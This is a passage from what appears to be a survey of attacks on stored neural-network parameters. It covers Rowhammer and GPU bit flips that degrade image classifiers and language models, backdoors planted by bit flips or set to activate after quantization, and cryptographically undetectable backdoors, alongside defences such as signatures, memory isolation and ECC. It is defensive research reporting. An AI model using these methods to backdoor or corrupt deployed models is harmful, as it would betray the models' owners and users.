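The results on sign bits seem to contradict Hong and colleagues, who concluded that sign flips could not do severe damage because they change a typical weight by at most 2. But Hong and colleagues flipped only top exponent bits in their ImageNet networks. Galil and colleagues also claim that sign flips usually do more damage than exponent flips in vision networks, but their comparison supports this only weakly. After ten flips, flipping sign bits had done more damage in six of eleven networks, and flipping exponent bits had done more in the other five.

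### The high-precision numbers in a quantized network

Most "quantized" networks still keep some values at higher precision. When a layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs, it adds up the products in a 32-bit integer to avoid overflow, and software usually stores the biases in 32 bits as well. This takes little extra memory because there are so few biases. In the small image and audio networks that Abumandour and colleagues studied, the 8-bit weights took up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits.

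Flipping one bit in a 32-bit bias can change its value far more than any single flip can change an 8-bit weight. If one step of the bias is worth 0.0001, flipping the bit worth 2³⁰ steps changes the bias by more than 100,000. The layer adds the corrupted bias to all the outputs of that kernel before later operations clip the result to a limited range. In a ResNet18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes, a single random flip in the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points and changed 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth. The median flip in an 8-bit weight did not lower accuracy and changed about 1% of those values by that much.

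Abumandour and colleagues turned this into an attack, CoarseHammer, that flips random bits only in the high-precision numbers. In tests that assumed the attacker could flip any of those bits, up to 32 flips reduced each of the six image and audio networks to the accuracy of random guessing in at least 89.8% of runs. For four of these networks, the median successful run took two to four flips, whereas Rakin and colleagues' search took between 6 and 19. ResNet50 was the hardest of the six, with a median of 14 flips. By contrast, 64 flips spread randomly over all the parameters left the median accuracy of most models almost unchanged.

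Quantizing weights to eight bits protects against random errors, because most bits belong to weights that a flip can't move far. It gives much less protection against an attacker who knows which few numbers are still stored in 32 bits. That knowledge remains useful after the owner retrains the network. In tests with up to four flips between rounds of further training, four of the six networks fell to chance accuracy in every run, although ResNet50 recovered enough between attacks to avoid this in 56% of runs. None of the six was an ImageNet classifier, so these counts are not directly comparable with the 11 to 17 flips in Rakin and colleagues' table.

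### Language models

A language model also picks its output by comparing logits, one for each possible next word or piece of a word, and a few flips can ruin it. Galil and colleagues flipped two sign bits in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, and its accuracy on 50 mathematics problems fell from 78% to 0%. Its answers became one sentence repeated over and over. One well-chosen exponent flip did the same to all three models they tested. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one flip is often enough even when the attacker can only reach 8-bit weights, though some cases took up to seven. CoarseHammer needed more flips on language models than on most of the smaller networks, with medians of up to 24, because the language models' high-precision numbers are floating-point and most random flips land harmlessly in the fraction.

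The results depend heavily on how the attacker chooses the bit. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used several published methods to pick 64 bits each in three language models. They then flipped each bit on its own, in 8-bit versions of the weights, and asked the model 1,140 multiple-choice questions. This table gives the number of bits, out of 64, that cost at least a tenth of the model's accuracy:

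| Method of choosing bits | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights (Galil and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest weights plus one gradient calculation | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| Gradient-ranked search (Rakin and colleagues) | 4 | 5 | 45 |
| AttentionBreaker, an evolutionary search from 2025 | 64 | 0 | 63 |

Choosing the largest weights barely worked here. The 8-bit format may be part of the reason, because flipping the top bit moves every weight by 128 steps, so large weights are no longer better targets. Gemma-2-2B withstood almost everything. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because its intermediate results contain fewer extreme values, but they have not tested the idea.

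Accuracy can also understate the damage. The questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Llama-2-7B scored only 47.1% before the attack, so it could stop working altogether and lose only about half its accuracy. Some bit flips made it give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth.

### Why early layers are weak in some networks and output layers in others

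Rakin and colleagues flipped twenty bits in either the first or the last layer of a quantized VGG16 that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Its accuracy was 10.06%, about the same as guessing, after the flips in the first layer and 84.61% after those in the last.

Two features of convolutional networks help explain the difference. An early kernel has only a few weights, and the layer reuses them at every position in the image, so one flip disturbs the layer's output across the whole image. Later layers then process that output and may amplify the disturbance. A weight in the last layer affects the logit of only one class, and 8-bit storage limits how far a flip can move that logit. A weight's position can also matter more than its size. ShuffleNetV2's largest weights are in its later layers, and flipping the sign of the largest one removed 0.13% of the accuracy, while flipping the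 sign of the largest one in the first ten layers removed 93.9%.

Amplification is possible but not certain. Galil and colleagues use the Lipschitz bound on it to motivate attacking early layers, but do not present it as proof that this is best.

Networks without convolutions can behave quite differently. In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) attacked a digit classifier with four fully connected layers, in which every output of one layer feeds every unit of the next. With one training setting, the gradient-ranked search put all its flips in the last layer. When they trained the same design with a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) ten times larger, the search put 56% of its flips in the second layer and 24% in the last. The number of flips needed to reduce the classifier to guessing changed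 by about 45. The weak point therefore depends on training as well as design, because training determines where the large gradients are.

The layer with the largest gradients may not be the weakest. When Hector and colleagues added a convolutional layer to the front of their digit classifier, the search still chose the last layer almost every time. An attack restricted to the new first layer needed over 50 fewer flips to reduce accuracy to 20%. The search evaluates flips one at a time, so it doesn't account for several flips in the first layer doing more harm together than their individual effects suggest. In the original classifier, which had no convolutional layer, restricting the attack to the first layer made it much less effective.

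More recent work also finds no one location that is weakest in every model. In the networks tested in *SANAI* (2026), a few early or narrow layers were fragile, while the large late layers, which hold most of the weights, were robust. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined models that control robots and found the most damaging bits in an early language-model layer of one and in the final action-producing layer of another. Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of the Qwen model above, lost 2.3% of its accuracy after 30 sign flips in its first five blocks and all of it after 14 flips chosen from the whole model. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report that the attention and output layers of language models are the most sensitive, but they give few details of their methods.

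### What a flip count measures

Hector and colleagues also criticised the usual way of comparing these attacks, which is to count the flips needed to reduce a network to guessing. They trained two designs, ResNet-20 and VGG-11, five times each from different random starting weights, and attacked every trained copy five times using different images. The ranges below run from the copy that was easiest to attack to the one that was hardest, each averaged over its five attacks:

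| Accuracy reduced to | Flips for ResNet-20 | Flips for VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

Most of the flips, and most of the variation in how many are needed, come after the network has already become useless. For VGG-11, an attacker needs fewer than ten flips to halve the number of correct answers but may need a hundred to remove the remaining accuracy. A defence that doubles the total number of flips needed might therefore do nothing to prevent the damage that matters. Comparing only one trained copy of each design can also make random variation in training look like a real difference between the designs.

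A single copy of a network can be misleading, as one published VGG-11 shows. An earlier paper by Rakin's group reported averages of 56.6 flips in one experiment and 16.4 in another for what was supposed to be the same network, and the group later released a copy that needed only 10. Hector and colleagues found that each layer of this copy had one weight with a size of about 3, while nearly all the others were close to zero. That weight set the step size for the whole layer, so flipping the top bit of any other weight also changed its value by about 3. None of the five copies they trained themselves had this pattern.

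They recommend that researchers limit the attacker to a fixed number of flips, or at least report several levels of accuracy, and test attacks restricted to one layer alongside the standard search. A fixed limit is also more realistic, because most attackers can cause only a limited number of faults. Galil and colleagues come close to this by listing the accuracy lost after each number of flips from one to ten. However, they tested only one trained copy of each public network, so their results don't show how much the counts would change if someone trained the same design again.

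## Parameter changes that leave ordinary accuracy intact

A parameter change that affects only a few inputs has little effect on average test accuracy. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes, so a classifier that starts to misclassify every hen but makes no other new errors loses at most 0.1 percentage points. If the errors occur only on inputs that carry a mark chosen by the attacker, accuracy may not fall at all, because no test photograph carries the mark.

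Chance variation also hides small losses in accuracy. A classifier that is right 92% of the time will typically score about 0.3 percentage points above or below that on a random sample of 10,000 images. An owner can check for changes by comparing the stored parameters with a trusted copy, but a customer who receives an already altered model has no such copy.

The attacker's goal therefore has two terms, and the attacker looks for parameters that make their sum small:

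loss on the chosen inputs, with the attacker's class counted as correct + loss on all other inputs, with the true class counted as correct.

The first term changes the model's outputs on the chosen inputs, and the second preserves its outputs on the rest. The terms can conflict when the two sets of inputs have similar features. The same two terms describe attacks that plant a false medical fact in a language model, or a trigger that alters a model's explanation.

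### Sending one class to another

Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, minimised this sum by flipping bits in 8-bit networks. Their search resembles the gradient-ranked search for untargeted damage, but at each step it keeps the flip that lowers the sum most. In their ImageNet test, they tried to make three networks classify hens as geese, first with only the first term and then with both. These are averages over three runs:

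| Network | Accuracy before | First term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 32.1% after 16.7 flips | 59.5% after 27.3 flips |
| ResNet-34 | 75.5% | 23.7% after 9.3 flips | 58.3% after 40.3 flips |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 1.2% after 13 flips | 34.0% after 45.3 flips |

In all of these attacks, the network classified nearly every hen as a goose, although the success rate is based on only 25 photographs of hens. The second term required more flips and preserved much of the accuracy, but not all of it. ResNet-18 lost almost ten points, which an owner who knew its usual score would notice. Rakin and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more room to satisfy both terms, which fits the poor result for MobileNetV2, the smallest of the three.

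Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, depended heavily on which class the attacker targeted and which class the model was made to mistake it for. VGG-11's accuracy fell from 91.6% to between 48.3% and 90.1%. On a real computer, two bit flips made VGG-11 misclassify 98.6% of the images in one class as another, while its accuracy on the other classes was 80.6%.

An attack with a narrower target should be easier to hide. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) describes an attack on a single input, such as one person's face, and argues that *T-BFA* is less stealthy because it affects many inputs. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023), the attacker also controls the training. The released model classifies the chosen image correctly, but flipping a single bit later makes the model misclassify it. Testing the model on that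 image before the flip would reveal no error.

### Adding a backdoor to a deployed model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger, such as a faint pattern added to a photograph. Researchers report the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Attackers add most backdoors during training, often through mislabelled examples, but they can also use bit flips to add one to a trained model while it runs.

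In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) inserted a trojan into a network with 32-bit weights by flipping only one bit. Earlier methods needed roughly ten to a hundred flips because they fixed the trigger first and then searched for bits to suit it. Li and colleagues first chose a weight in the last layer and then designed a trigger to exploit it.

In one illustration, a weight of 0.75 connects one feature to the logit of the attacker's class. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the weight to 1.5. On an ordinary image the feature might be 0.1, so the flip raises the logit by only 0.075, too little to change most predictions. The trigger raises the feature to 10, and the weight then adds 15 to the logit. It would have added 7.5 without the flip, so the trigger and the flip both contribute to the increase.

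On average across four image datasets, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and reduced accuracy by 0.06%. A routine accuracy test would be very unlikely to reveal a loss that small. The attacker needs the same kind of access as in Rakin and colleagues' untargeted attack.

These figures assume that the attacker flips the intended bit and no others. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, point out that Rowhammer also flips neighbouring bits and the vulnerable cells differ from chip to chip. An unplanned flip in an exponent bit can ruin the model, so a backdoor that works on one chip may fail on another. They consider the results of some earlier attacks dependent on a favourable device, including *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), which achieved a 94% success rate and over 91% accuracy on real hardware.

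Their own method starts from a map of the bit flips that a particular chip produces. It tries different placements of the model's data in memory, calculates the combined effect of the resulting flips, and keeps a placement only if it improves the backdoor and accuracy stays above a set limit. On three memory chips and two CIFAR-10 networks, the method achieved success rates close to 90% with accuracy above 83%. It is more reliable across devices, but a drop in accuracy to 83% would be easy to notice, since the ResNet-20 that Rakin and colleagues attacked scored 91.9% on the same dataset.

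### Removing robustness to altered inputs

An attacker can also make the classifier easier to fool later without changing its answers on ordinary inputs. Suppose the mole classifier receives a third measurement, x₃, which is zero for every ordinary mole and has a weight of zero in the margin. Changing that weight to 20 alters no ordinary prediction, but it reduces the distance from the mole at (1.5, 1.4) to the decision boundary from 0.18 to 0.4 / √(2² + 1² + 20²) ≈ 0.02. Someone who can alter x₃ can then change the mole's classification with a change only a ninth as large. Photographs probably offer many opportunities for this attack, because many patterns of pixels hardly vary between one ordinary picture and the next.

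Yu, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, searched for small parameter changes of this kind in real networks. They found changes that lowered accuracy only a little but made the networks significantly less robust to several methods of altering inputs. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) applies the idea to stored bits. It uses a gradient-based search to choose which bits to flip in a network already defended against adversarial examples. It reports that the flips make attacks on the input almost as easy as they were before the defence was added, with negligible loss of accuracy.

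The owner of such a network would notice the change only by repeating the robustness tests, which take much longer than measuring accuracy. The attack does no harm until someone alters an input.

### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Engineers often download a model at full precision and quantize it before use. Rounding changes every weight slightly, and a dishonest supplier can choose the original weights so that these changes alter the model's behavior in a way the supplier wants. If every weight is just past the midpoint between two quantization levels, the rounding errors can all shift a logit in the same direction instead of mostly cancelling.

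*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes how to train a model with a backdoor that becomes effective when the user quantizes the model. One part of the training objective keeps images containing the trigger out of the attacker's chosen class at full precision, and another puts them into that class after quantization. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 9% to 29% of triggered images at full precision and on 96% to 100% after quantization to 4 bits. Accuracy on ordinary images did not drop.

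Evans and Tanner repeated the experiment alongside a control model with an ordinary backdoor. Both models were about 83% accurate at 32 bits. At that precision, the control's backdoor already worked on 94.9% of triggered images, while the other model became vulnerable only at lower precision. At 8 bits, both attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Testing the compressed model is therefore necessary, but testing its accuracy is not enough. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), the backdoored models lost at most 0.7% of their accuracy before compression and at most another 0.5% after it, on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. Searching for backdoors before compression may miss them, and *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) examines how existing detectors lose their ability to recognise backdoored models after quantization.

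### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

All these attacks evade particular tests, and a better test might catch them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a backdoor could evade every practical test. They imagined a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier, then sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

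In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier labels the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from one that an honest trainer would have produced. That is, the algorithm's probability of answering "backdoored" must differ between the two cases by an amount that shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of n (1/n, 1/n², and so on) as the security parameter n grows. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

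The first theorem concerns an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers. It covers every training procedure and every kind of classifier, and requires only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

In a simplified version, the attacker divides the input's numbers into n groups and chooses a secret bit for each. The altered network checks whether the number of non-negative entries in every group has the parity (odd or even) set by that group's bit. A given input passes by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who knows the secret can make any input pass by changing the signs of at most n entries. When an input passes, the network replaces its normal answer with the one the attacker has encoded in another entry.

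Anyone who can read this network can find the secret bits in it. The full construction therefore replaces them with a digital signature, which needs a private key to create but only a public key to check. The network contains only the public key. Without the private key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree, even if it can see the parameters. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help it create new ones.

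However, this theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from an inspector with the full parameters, who may be able to see that the network contains a signature checker. The inspector could then reject the model even without knowing how to trigger the backdoor.

Further training may not remove such a change. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network whose units output only 0 or 1 can be rebuilt so that gradient descent never changes it. Their method runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote. Altering any one weight slightly cannot change the vote, so every gradient is zero. The proof does not cover methods that change many weights at once without following the gradient.

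### A backdoor hidden from someone with every parameter

The second theorem gives the inspector all the parameters, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. It covers a much smaller class of models, those trained with random Fourier features. These have one hidden layer, and their prediction is the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and the bᵢ at random between 0 and 1, and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer does the same but chooses a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k lies very close to a whole number plus one half.

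Adding k to any input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ·k = 3.5, adding k changes the sum to 3.6 and the cosine to −0.81. Because every term reverses, the prediction reverses too, whatever the output weights are. The proof requires that the original score not be too close to zero, because gᵢ·k is only approximately a half-integer. The vector k changes few entries of the input and is short compared with the input's dimension.

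The altered gᵢ lie in thin parallel layers, so their distribution is nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knew the direction of k could easily detect the layers. Without that direction, distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones would mean solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution to that problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about short vectors in lattices. The theorem assumes that no such algorithm exists, as cryptographers conjecture.

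Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Its security depends on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves few coordinates.

These theorems make it hard to certify a finished classifier as robust. Even if a training method covered by the theorems always produced classifiers without adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier that looks the same to every efficient test but has an adversarial example near every input. Proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would not be enough, because the trainer could have tampered with just the random numbers. The customer would also have to supply those numbers or verify where they came from.

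The theorems do not show that someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in any deep network. In ordinary deep learning, training changes the random starting weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of the second kind would survive. This kind of backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to obtain k.

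### Later constructions and what the key is worth

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine construction with two standard Python libraries, which shows that the attack needs no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests detected no difference between clean and backdoored models. This result adds little evidence that detection is impossible, because a few tests cannot establish that every efficient test would fail.

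Other researchers have tried to cover more realistic networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that its backdoors are undetectable to an inspector with the full parameters, and that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. The result also requires honest trainers to obfuscate their models, which almost no one does, and known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use.

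In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a sparse pattern to the fully connected layers of an ordinary pretrained image classifier and hide the pattern under random noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 93.5% of triggered images for ResNet-18 and over 99% for two other designs. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing.

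The proof, which assumes that sparse PCA is hard, compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has received the same kind of noise, not with the original. Someone who has the original can see that the weights differ. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points across the tests, and the larger losses could alert a customer who knew what score to expect. The guarantee applies as layers grow very wide, so it may provide little assurance about a network of a particular size. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also works with modern networks, but it only conjectures that its backdoors are undetectable. It argues that every trained network already contains directions an attacker could use, so the attacker only needs to find one.

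Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key to a backdoor made by the cosine construction can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The theorem about detection still holds, but if they are right, the key may give its holder no real advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their triggers were far smaller than naturally occurring adversarial perturbations.

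Bogdanov and colleagues offer a construction in which the key does help. It covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one only with an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. Compressing the input a hundredfold would make this about 0.1, so the guarantee is strong only when the compression is severe.

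Their key produces an unusual kind of adversarial example, a change to the input that leaves the output almost the same rather than a small change that alters it greatly. This could help someone pass off one input as another, but it would not let a bank's supplier turn a refusal into an approval.

How a backdoor enters the model also affects how hard it is for a defender to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples cannot create a trigger rule that is easy to install but hard for others to learn. If training can teach the rule to the model, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. The defender must already have examples of triggered inputs, however, and getting them may be the hardest part. The result is consistent with that of Goldwasser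 and colleagues, whose attacker tampers with the network or its random numbers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed running the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. Inputs that differ by much less than the size of the noise then get nearly the same answer, so a small trigger stops working. But more noise makes ordinary predictions worse, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger.

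*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) identifies another weakness in this method. A dishonest trainer who wants to control the answer for one input can corrupt the answers for all nearby inputs. Averaging over those inputs then returns the wrong answer, and overall accuracy hardly changes.

Their alternative queries the model far from the suspicious input. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the method picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three queries looks random, so the chance that any of the answers is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common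 result makes an error very unlikely.

The same approach works for a model if the true answers have a suitable structure. The value of a linear function at one point follows from its values at other points, so the defender can query the model on random, ordinary-looking inputs and combine the answers. The 2024 paper proves versions of this for true labels close to linear functions, polynomials, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs assume nothing about how the attacker built the model, except that it has a level of accuracy the defender can check. They do require the true labels to have the assumed structure, and no one has shown that the labels of photographs have one of this kind.

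The usual remedy for deep classifiers is to train the model a little further on clean data, but Choudhary and colleagues found that this reduced their attack's success inconsistently. Defences also have theoretical limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. When computing power is realistically limited, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

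## How parameters are altered in running machines and what protects them

Someone can change a model's parameters in a stored file or after a machine has loaded them into memory. Memory errors can also change them by accident. Each route needs its own safeguard, and one that works almost perfectly on files may give no protection in memory.

### Altered files

A model is usually delivered as a file to the machine that runs it. In *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, Duan, Bai and Yang (2026) list places where someone could alter the file on the way, including cloud storage, shared model repositories and the automated pipelines that deliver updates. They also cite tampered models that researchers have already found in public repositories, some with backdoors that survive further training.

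The standard safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from every bit of the file. The publisher signs the hash with a private key. The recipient recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one of the file's billions of bits produces a different hash, and no one knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The check takes little computation because the computer reads the file only once.

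A hash treats the parameters as bytes, so it works as well on an opaque model as on a short list of rules. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the model was sound when the publisher signed it. A publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor, deliberately or by mistake. The signature on a full-precision file also stays valid if the file contains a backdoor that becomes active only after the customer quantizes the model.

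Duan and colleagues try to make the stored parameters harder to damage as well as easier to check. They add redundancy to the weights so that software can repair some changes when it loads the file. They also use a secret key to reorder and rescale the units in each layer without changing what the network computes. For example, doubling the weights that feed a ReLU unit and halving the weights that leave it leaves the result unchanged, because ReLU(2a) × b/2 = ReLU(a) × b. An attacker who planned the changes on a public copy of the model will change the wrong weights.

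An attacker who can read the rearranged weights can still compute new gradients on them, which is one reason the defence adds redundancy. On three datasets of small photographs, the defence reduced the success of several kinds of attack more than earlier defences did, with what Duan and colleagues call moderate overhead. The defence covers only changes made before the machine loads the file. An ordinary signature check has the same limit unless the owner repeats it while the model runs. Each repeat requires reading every parameter again, and an altered model can give wrong answers between checks.

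### Privileged software

A program with administrator rights can usually write to the memory of other programs. It can therefore set any parameter of a loaded model to any value, and the original file will still pass its signature check.

The usual safeguard is a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX or ARM's TrustZone, a protected area that even the operating system can't read or change. Protecting a whole model this way is difficult because large models need a lot of memory and usually a graphics card, which the protection would also have to cover. Duan and colleagues put only their secret keys and the code that uses them in the protected area and leave the parameters outside. Their guarantees assume that nobody opens the hardware or works out the secrets from side channels, such as timing or power use.

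Limiting who has administrator rights takes fewer resources, but it works only if ordinary users cannot obtain those rights, and Rowhammer can let them do so.

### Rowhammer on ordinary processors

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Each time a program opens a row, it slightly speeds up the leakage in the rows beside it. If it does this often enough before the next refresh, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip.

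Flipping a bit takes fewer row openings in newer memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements of 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for its successor DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, the low-power version. The difficult part for an attacker who can run a program on the machine is getting the operating system to place the victim's parameters on cells that flip.

Since DDR4, memory chips have included a defence called target row refresh. The chip detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes the neighbouring rows early. But it can track only a few rows at once, so attackers get around it by opening decoy rows as well. Abumandour and colleagues ran CoarseHammer, their attack on high-precision numbers, on a server whose DDR4 memory had this defence, and still found about 37 flippable bits in every million. After preparation, each attack took 24 to 32 seconds,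 and fewer than 3% of attempts crashed the victim's program.

Keeping different programs' data physically apart offers stronger protection. A system called ZebRAM separates rows of data with unused rows, which can take up half the memory. A later system, Citadel, gives each program its own region and uses an average of 7.2% more memory. Abumandour and colleagues expect either system to stop Rowhammer attacks by one program on another, but neither would stop a program that already has administrator rights. The specification for DDR5 memory now includes a counter for every row, which should be much harder to evade, but existing machines would need new memory to use it.

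### Graphics cards

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In July 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar published the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000, which has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They produced only eight bit flips across four banks (sections of a memory chip), but some of the flips could reach the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, which was enough to damage a model. A single flip lowered the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

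The attacker needed only an ordinary user's permission to run programs on the GPU, but had to share the GPU with the victim. This makes cloud services the main concern, since several customers may take turns on one GPU. The attack also required turning off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors. The researchers told Nvidia about the attack in January 2025. In its July notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), Nvidia pointed to their finding that ECC solved the problem. Turning ECC on slows some machine-learning work by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the GPU's memory. Some cloud providers let customers leave it off.

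Three attacks published in April 2026 took control of the host computer by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory a program can reach. The IOMMU is the part of a computer that limits which areas of main memory a device such as a graphics card can use. Schneier (2026) reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only with the IOMMU off, which is a common default. The third, GPUBreach, worked with it on.

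An attacker who takes over the host and gains administrator rights can rewrite any unprotected parameter on the machine, and no longer depends on which memory cells are weak. The GPUBreach team told Nvidia about its attack in November 2025. CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reports that Nvidia said it might update its earlier notice and that Google paid the researchers a bounty.

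All these attacks still failed when ECC was on. Then, in August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to open the rows next to the target far more often than the decoys. The resulting increase in flips was enormous:

| Attack | Made public | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Classifier accuracy below 1% |
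| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Control of the host with ECC on |

The GPUThor team also produced flips on the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000. The A5000 was the most vulnerable card, with about 377,000 flips per gigabyte. But the team rented these three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on, so they demonstrated the attack on ECC only on their own A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the takeover worked with ECC on all four cards, which is more than the paper demonstrated.

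On the A6000 with ECC on, attacks on four banks caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, about one an hour. Each of these stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. The attacks also caused one error that ECC repaired incorrectly without any warning. Preparing a takeover took about four days, and the takeover took less than two minutes. The silent error allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on, while the detected errors could be used only with the IOMMU off, during the 10 milliseconds or so before the card stopped its programs.

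One silent error in four banks is far too few for an attacker to flip a particular weight directly. A more plausible threat to a model on this card is an attacker who takes over the host and then changes the weights as an administrator.

Nvidia issued a new notice in August, summarised by OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power among research institutions. The notice recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each card. OSG warns that neither ECC nor a driver update is a complete defence. Lin and colleagues suggest watching for sudden rises in the card's count of repaired errors, although they found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

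Lin and colleagues found no flips on the cards they tested with GDDR6X, newer GDDR6 or HBM (the memory in most large data-centre GPUs). They argue that triple flips would also defeat ECC on server cards such as the A100, but they have not produced any on those cards. All the GPU attacks described here are research demonstrations, and neither OSG nor The Next Web reports any use of GPUThor by criminals or governments. The lack of reports is limited reassurance, since a silent change to a weight would leave little evidence. The team planned to release its attack code on 15 November 2026.

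### What error correction can repair

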